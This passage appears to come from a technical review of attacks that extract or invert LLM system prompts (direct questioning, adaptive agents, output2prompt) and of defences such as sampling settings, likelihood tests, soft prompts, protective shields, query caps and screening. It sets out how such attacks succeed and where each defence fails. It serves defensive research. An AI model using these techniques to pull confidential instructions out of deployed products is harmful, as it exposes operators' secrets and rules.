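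Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, used an AI agent to question 41 commercial models about their system prompts, and report success on all 41. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers, with an average consistency score of at least 0.7. This doesn't show that the recovered prompts were accurate. They graded 2% of the results as verbatim, 29% as describing specific rules in detail, and 68% as containing only a basic identity and general principles.

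A model can also be consistently wrong. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong company as their developer, and six of these never named the right one. A model that researchers reach directly through an API may have no hidden prompt, in which case a consistent answer would describe habits from its training. Zheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy (r = 0.94), but only in tests where the model had a known prompt to recover.

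The results are more convincing where the researchers could compare the extracted prompt with a real one. The prompt extracted from xAI's Grok had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the version xAI has published. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the similarity with text taken from the software was 0.94. Extraction was usually easy, as 33 of the 41 models answered a single direct question about their instructions.

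Li and colleagues found that direct attacks were less successful at extracting longer and more structured prompts. They used 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from a role description of about 100 tokens to production prompts of more than 4,000 tokens with tools, procedures and safety rules. The attacks were also less successful when the software showed the user only the final answer, without the model's reasoning or its record of tool use.

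The low average recovery is consistent with the high leak rates on commercial platforms. Yang and colleagues counted an application as leaking if any of their queries produced a stable leak, while Li and colleagues averaged how closely the recovered text matched the original. For direct requests, keyword recall averaged 16.5% with a standard deviation of 29.4 points. This suggests that most attempts recovered very little but a few recovered a lot, and those few matter more to an attacker who can keep trying.

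### Inversion compared with direct leaking

Two of the 2026 studies compared inversion with methods that ask for the prompt:

| Test | Inversion | Fixed requests for the prompt | Adaptive questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, five production assistants (cosine similarity) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Li and colleagues, 150 prompts on GPT-4o (keyword recall) | 0.3% | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| Li and colleagues, six agents (keyword recall) | 0% to 3.9% | 0% | 4.0% to 76.9% |

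The researchers developed the adaptive methods themselves, using a language model to choose each new question based on earlier answers. The cosine similarities come from a newer embedding model than the one Zhang and colleagues used, so 0.42 is not comparable with their scores in the eighties and nineties.

Inversion did badly in all three tests, but the conditions did not suit it. Li and colleagues used output2prompt, which was trained on prompts of about 200 tokens and can write at most 256, so it could not have reproduced more than about 6% of a 4,000-token prompt. An agent that responds with actions also provides much less text than a chatbot that lists 64 facts about itself. A larger inverter trained on real system prompts might do considerably better, but nobody has yet shown this on current products.

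For now, direct leaking is the larger practical risk. It requires no training data and often works with one question. It can also expose details that inversion tends to miss, such as exact rules, worked examples and access keys. Inversion is more useful to someone who can't ask for the prompt, for example because they have only another user's published text or the product accepts only a fixed list of questions. It may also be enough for a competitor who wants to copy a product's general role and can write the detailed rules themselves.

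A response-matching filter stops verbatim leaks, but only 2% of the extractions by Zheng and colleagues were verbatim. Most of the models described their instructions in other words, as GPT-5-mini did in Jawad and Brunel's tests. Even with such a filter in place, an attacker therefore has little reason to train an inverter, because a direct question may already produce a description that the filter lets through.

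## Defences that do not depend on matching text

A response-matching filter does little against a model that paraphrases its prompt or an attacker who infers the prompt from ordinary replies. Researchers have therefore tried other defences, such as changing how the model picks its words, testing replies for statistical traces of the prompt, replacing the prompt with something unreadable, and screening users' requests. They tested some of these only against requests to state the prompt and others only against inversion of user prompts, so there is little evidence about how well they protect a system prompt against inversion.

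### Sampling settings

In 2023, Morris and colleagues tested temperature and two other common sampling settings as defences. *Top-k* sampling limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling limits it to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. An attacker who estimates probabilities from many replies sees them only after these settings have changed them, so the researchers applied each setting to the probabilities from the base version of Llama 2 7B before giving them to their inverter.

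The inverter worked best at a temperature of 1 and less well at higher or lower temperatures. Top-k and top-p sampling also made it less effective unless they kept almost all of the distribution. But the settings that protected the prompt also moved the model's output further from normal.

The temperature result probably makes this defence look stronger than it is, because the inverter was trained on probabilities at a temperature of 1. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so an attacker with accurate logprobs can reverse it. If a model has logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1.5 shrinks the gaps between neighbouring logprobs from 1 to 0.67, and multiplying the gaps by 1.5 restores them. An attacker who doesn't know the temperature could try several values.

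Top-k and top-p are harder to reverse because they set most of the probabilities to zero. But the remaining values may still reveal something about the prompt, since the search algorithm SODA recovered very short prompts from a small part of the list of probabilities.

### Returning only text at temperature zero

Morris and colleagues ended their paper with different advice, writing that the only foolproof protection for a text-generation service is to return no probabilities and set the temperature to zero. This seems to contradict their reason for testing the sampling settings, which was that greedy decoding (temperature zero) makes the probabilities easy to reconstruct.

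The advice to use greedy decoding works only if the operator also removes the logit bias. Under greedy decoding, a caller who can set a bias can measure exactly how much bias each token needs to be selected. Without a bias, the caller sees only the top-ranked token, and repeating the query returns the same one.

Even then, it mainly protects another user's prompt, since an attacker who can't add questions gets only one reply to it. An attacker who wants a system prompt can ask different questions and get a different reply to each. For example, a customer could ask the bike shop's chatbot for various discounts and see where the answer changes from yes to no. If the chatbot follows its instructions, six well-chosen questions are enough to find any whole-number limit from 0% to 50%. Output2prompt would also still get varied texts, because each of its requests asks for 16 different items.

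Temperature zero can make a reply more revealing. In the earlier example, the chatbot mentioned repairs in 60% of replies under prompt A and 40% under prompt B. If that choice depended on a single token, at temperature zero the chatbot would mention repairs every time under A and never under B, so one reply would be enough to tell the prompts apart. But if the rates were 45% and 30%, it would never mention repairs under either prompt, and the attacker would have to ask something else.

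These are arguments rather than test results, as Morris and colleagues did not test their advice on system prompts. The evidence about direct requests is better because Jawad and Brunel ran their attacks at temperature zero. GPT-4.1-mini still reproduced its prompt almost word for word in most of the attacks on one set of prompts.

### Tests against text-based inverters

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* tested whether changes to the model's output would stop Inv2A and output2prompt. Each inverter had to recover a user prompt from a single reply, and the target was Llama 2 Chat:

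| Temperature | Output2prompt: BLEU | Output2prompt: exact match | Inv2A: BLEU | Inv2A: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.6 | 5.80% | 35.4 | 6.90% |
| 1.0 | 29.1 | 5.90% | 34.8 | 6.95% |
| 2.0 | 24.5 | 3.95% | 30.1 | 4.55% |

Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 reduced Inv2A's exact matches by about a third but its BLEU score by only 14%. The researchers combined temperature with top-k and top-p sampling, which would have kept very unlikely words out of the replies even at a temperature of 2. They report that recovery became much worse at higher temperatures, but such settings would also make the replies less useful to customers.

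The effect of temperature depends on how many replies the attacker has. With 64 replies per prompt, output2prompt did worse at a lower temperature because the replies were more alike. A lower temperature slightly helps an attacker with only one reply, because it makes that reply more typical. An operator can't choose a temperature that is best against both kinds of attacker.

The researchers also varied top-k and top-p, and Inv2A remained effective. When they replaced words in the replies with synonyms, as an operator might do before sending them, Inv2A still did better than output2prompt. However, that comparison doesn't show how much of the prompt either attack recovers, which an operator needs to know. Running a compressed version of the target model, with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, gave no obvious protection either. Inv2A had a BLEU score of 36.1 on that version without retraining.

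The researchers also added small random numbers to calculations in the model's first layer, because their measurements suggested that the early layers carried most of the information Inv2A uses. This noise reduced recovery more than the sampling settings did, but it also made the model worse at its normal task. The best compromise they found lowered the model's BLEU score on ordinary output by about 8%.

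An operator can add such noise only if it runs the model itself. An attacker might recover some of the lost accuracy by training a new inverter on the noisy model's replies. The researchers call their work on defences preliminary and tested these defences only on user prompts.

### Testing whether a reply depends on the prompt

*PromptKeeper* describes a defence that looks for statistical signs of the prompt in each reply. It relies on the reply's mean log-likelihood, M, which is the average logprob of the reply's tokens when the model has the real system prompt and the user's query. The defence works as follows:

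1. Before launch, the operator collects replies that the model wrote with the prompt and replies that it wrote without the prompt to unrelated queries. The operator records how M is distributed in each group.
2. When the model writes a new reply, the software calculates M from the probabilities that the model has just produced.
3. The software divides the density of the first distribution at that value by the density of the second. A high ratio suggests that the reply depends on the prompt.
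4. If the ratio is below a cutoff, the user gets the reply. Otherwise the model writes a new reply with a dummy prompt, and the user gets that one.

Suppose that M averages −0.4 for the bike shop's replies with the prompt and −1.0 for those without it, and that M is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 0.2. A reply with M = −0.5 is about 20 times as likely in the first group as in the second, so the software replaces it. For a reply with M = −0.9, the ratio is reversed, so the software sends it to the user.

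This test can catch a paraphrase or a translation that shares no words with the prompt. But M also depends on how predictable the reply is in general. "Sure, I can do that" may have a high likelihood with or without the shop's prompt, so the test might flag it. Calculating the likelihood again without the prompt would help to separate such replies from leaks, but it would require another run of the model.

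The choice of cutoff involves a more serious trade-off. In its main tests, *PromptKeeper* sets the cutoff so that only 5% of replies in the with-prompt group would pass. That group consists of replies to ordinary queries, so if real customers ask similar questions, the model would have to rewrite about 95% of its replies with the dummy prompt, and the shop's own instructions would have little effect. Yet *PromptKeeper* reports that the model stays useful and efficient in normal conversations, which is hard to reconcile with this cutoff unless customers' questions differ from those used to set it.

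The dummy prompt has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions. It is meant to avoid visible refusals, which an attacker can use to check guesses. *PromptKeeper* also demonstrates that attack on system prompts.

A user could still notice that a reply has been replaced. A model with a general prompt doesn't know the shop's returns policy, so it may give a wrong or vague answer to a customer who asks about it. Generating the second reply also takes extra time, which a user could measure.

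The developers tested the defence on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 280 system prompts, including 79 real ones from the GPT Store. They attacked it with 16 queries that ask for the prompt and with output2prompt. *PromptKeeper* reports robust protection against both kinds of attack, which is some of the most direct evidence about defending system prompts against inversion. However, the threat model assumes that attackers see only text, so the results don't apply to interfaces that return logprobs. Companies that rent a closed model may also be unable to use the defence, because it requires calculating the likelihood of replies that the model wrote without the prompt, which commercial APIs often don't allow.

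### Replacing the prompt with a substitute

Another approach is to make the prompt's text useless if it leaks. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, replaced system prompts with substitutes that look meaningless but have the same effect on the model. They started with a random substitute and had a program adjust it until the model's replies to sample requests were close to those it gave with the original prompt.

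The first substitutes were made of ordinary tokens, and they worked fairly well but still revealed the instructions. When the original prompt told the model to reply with a pirate accent, the program produced a string of nonsense that included the words "Speak pirate tone".

They then tried a *soft prompt*, a series of vectors that go directly into the model in place of the vectors for normal tokens. Most such vectors don't correspond to any token, so there is no exact way to turn them back into text. The researchers measured how closely the resulting replies matched replies from the original prompt, using BLEU. For comparison, they also ran the original prompt a second time, since sampling produces different replies each time:

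| | No system prompt | Original prompt, second run | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, answering questions | 18.1 | 37.1 | 40.3 |
| Short prompts, summarising news | 13.8 | 42.4 | 46.6 |
| One leaked GPT Store prompt | 28.1 | 36.3 | 40.4 |

The soft prompts matched the original prompts' replies slightly better than the originals did. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, because the researchers kept the best value each measure reached during optimisation. The result still suggests that the soft prompts preserved most of the original behaviour on these tasks.

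Pape and colleagues tested whether the soft prompts leaked, using the 105 extraction queries from the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues. With a normal prompt for the pirate style, an average of 27 queries recovered at least 90% of its tokens, but none did with a soft prompt. An attacker who had both the soft prompt and the model could recover fragments such as "pirate accent", but an ordinary user has neither.

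The researchers did not test an inverter that works from replies, but there is strong reason to expect that one would succeed. If the substitute gives every reply the same probability as the original prompt does, the factors in Bayes' rule are also the same, so an attacker who reads the replies learns just as much about the original instructions as before. Protection against inversion therefore weakens as the substitute gets better at matching the original prompt's replies.

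A model prompted to talk like a pirate still does so when the prompt's wording is hidden, so anyone who chats with it can write a new prompt asking for a pirate accent. A competitor copying the product doesn't need the original words, and PRSA was designed to find a different prompt that does the same job.

Soft prompts could still protect text that has no effect on replies, such as a developer's private notes, because nothing in the optimisation favours preserving it. For the same reason, they may lose rules that matter but rarely apply. Pape and colleagues used 640 sample requests for each task. If none of a shop's sample requests mentioned a stolen bike, the soft prompt might not preserve the shop's instructions for that case.

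The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters and a way to insert vectors, which most commercial APIs do not provide. ProxyPrompt, a similar method that Zhuang and colleagues published in 2025, has the same requirements. According to Zheng and colleagues, it also needs representative queries and 50 passes of optimisation. It is also designed to preserve the model's answers to normal questions, so the argument about inversion applies to it.

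### Adding protective text to the prompt

Operators that use a closed model can still change the text of the prompt. The simplest defence is to add an instruction not to disclose it. Das and colleagues tested this and a "sandwich" defence, which puts such instructions before and after the prompt.

On GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, the instruction stopped all three of their attacks, and the sandwich defence let through at most 1% of attempts. Both did much worse on Gemma-2, where attacks succeeded in 65% to 75% of cases with the instruction and 19% to 68% with the sandwich defence. The exact figures for the instruction may be unreliable, because the researchers report identical success rates for all three attacks on every model and set of prompts, which is unlikely for different attacks.

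Jawad and Brunel developed a more systematic version called prompt sensitivity minimization (PSM). It leaves the original prompt unchanged and adds a short protective text, the "shield", at the end. A language model writes the shield by trial and error:

1. GPT-4o-mini proposes five shields.
2. The software tests each one with 50 attack queries and a set of normal questions.
3. GPT-4o-mini sees the best shields so far with their scores and proposes five more.
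4. The process continues for up to ten rounds, or until a shield leaks little enough and preserves the quality of normal answers.

For each attack query a, the software calculates Rₐ, the share of the prompt's tokens that appear in the reply in the same order. It combines the 50 results into one leakage score:

L = (1/10) × ln(Σₐ exp(10 × Rₐ))

This formula gives most weight to the most successful attack, but small improvements against the others also lower L. The search can stop when L is below 0.65. At that threshold, one attack can still recover 64% of the prompt's tokens if the other 49 recover nothing, but if all 50 are equally successful, each can recover at most 26%.

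The researchers then tested the finished shields with different attack queries. On 30 application-style prompts, these shares of the attacks from one published collection revealed the prompt's meaning:

| | No defence | Instruction not to disclose | PSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

PSM also worked when the attacks asked for a reply in another language, with attack success rates of 3% to 9%, and was much more effective than the 5-gram filter there. The highest attack success rate in any PSM test was 13%, for polite requests to GPT-5-mini.

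Zheng and colleagues found that a protective instruction describing known attacks reduced extraction by 18.4%, which they called the practical upper bound for defences that only add text to the prompt. PSM also only adds text, through an ordinary API, but achieved a much larger reduction. This casts doubt on the claimed bound, although the two studies used different attacks and measures.

Jawad and Brunel did not test PSM against inversion, but they measured how close normal answers stayed to reference answers from GPT-4o. Average scores with the shield were between 99.7% and 114.8% of those without it. If the shield hardly changes normal answers, it also leaves most of the evidence about the prompt in them. The shield might make the model more cautious when a user asks it to describe itself, which would affect output2prompt, but an attacker could use less direct questions. In the test by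 Li and colleagues described earlier, an ordinary instruction not to disclose the prompt made almost no difference to output2prompt's score.

### Limiting and screening requests

A cap on the number of queries works best against attacks that need many of them. The fastest text-only search for token probabilities takes about 15,000 queries for one step of output. With a limit of 100 queries a day, a single account would need 150 days. An attacker could use 150 accounts instead, but the operator would be more likely to notice.

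The same cap would not affect output2prompt, which needs four requests, or PRSA, which can work with one. It would also do little against direct leaking, since a single question was enough to get an answer about their instructions from most of the commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

An operator can also screen requests before the model sees them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a defence whose first stage examines each query separately. This stage looks for explicit requests for the instructions, commands to ignore them, and less direct attempts such as asking the model to fill in a template that contains its prompt. The developers expect it to work against naive attacks. Zhang and colleagues (2023) thought a classifier for unusual queries would make extraction harder, but that an attacker with enough resources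 could probably get round it.

Inversion is a different problem for a classifier because the attacker's questions can be ordinary. Suppose the bike shop's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, and 1% of honest customers ask what it can do. If ten attackers ask the same question, a detector that always flags it will flag about 1,010 people, 99% of whom are customers. A more selective detector could flag only people who ask all four of output2prompt's questions and request 16 answers to each, but the attacker could reword the questions or spread them over several accounts.

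### Which defences researchers have tested

The table shows what each defence could block, and whether the studies above tested it against requests for the prompt and against inversion:

| Defence | What it could block | Main cost | Requests for the prompt | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-k and top-p | Accurate estimates of probabilities | Less natural replies | Not tested | User prompts only; weak against text-based inverters |
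| Text only at temperature zero | Probabilities and repeated sampling | No logprobs, logit bias or variety | Models still leaked | Not tested on system prompts |
| Noise in the model's first layer | Traces of the prompt in replies | About 8% of BLEU on normal output | Not tested | User prompts only; better than sampling settings |
| Likelihood test with a dummy prompt | Replies that depend on the prompt | Extra replies, and less use of the real prompt | Protection reported | Protection against output2prompt reported |
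| Soft prompt | The original wording | Access to the model, and hundreds of sample requests | No leaks from 105 queries | Not tested |
| Instruction not to disclose | Direct requests | Very low | Results vary by model | Almost no effect on output2prompt |
| PSM | Direct requests | Many test queries before launch | 0% to 13% success | Not tested |
| Cap on queries | Large searches for probabilities | Inconvenience for heavy users | Not tested | Not tested |

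The results in the last two columns come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that success against direct requests poorly predicts success against inversion. An instruction not to disclose the prompt can stop a model from reciting it, but the model still has to follow the prompt when it answers other questions.

### Designs that need no secret prompt

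An operator can avoid much of the problem by keeping secrets out of the prompt. OWASP recommends this for access keys and for rules that control what users may do. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their attacks in 2023 that "prompts are not secrets".

The travel planner's prompt contained the key to a map service, but the model doesn't need the key to plan a route. It can output the names of the places, and a separate program can add the key and send the request to the map service. Nothing the model produces then depends on the key, including its text, probabilities and hidden states. A useful prompt can't have this complete independence, which protects the key against every attack on the model's output. The operator still has to protect the separate program, but can use ordinary security methods to do so.

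Rules need a slightly different design, because users can usually discover them by trial and error. The bike shop could have its checkout software reject any discount above ten percent, whatever the chatbot has offered. A customer could still find out the limit but could not get a bigger discount by tricking the chatbot. The chatbot could also check each discount against the checkout's limit before offering it, so that customers are not offered discounts that the checkout then rejects.

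The same approach works for private documents and personal data. The software can check what the user is allowed to see and give the model only that material. A user who extracts the whole prompt gets nothing they weren't already allowed to read.

These designs don't protect the instructions that make a product distinctive, but an operator can decide not to rely on keeping those instructions secret. Anthropic and xAI, for example, have published versions of the system prompts for Claude and Grok. Publishing a prompt lets customers see the instructions behind the answers they get and leaves attackers little reason to reconstruct it. But it also lets competitors copy the prompt immediately, which matters most to a small company whose product is little more than a prompt on someone else's model.

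Customers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Extraction and inversion can help them check this. Zheng and colleagues extracted a prompt from Grok that was similar but not identical to the published version. A difference like that could mean that the company had changed the prompt or that the extraction was inaccurate, so it is a reason to ask the company but doesn't prove that the published version is wrong.
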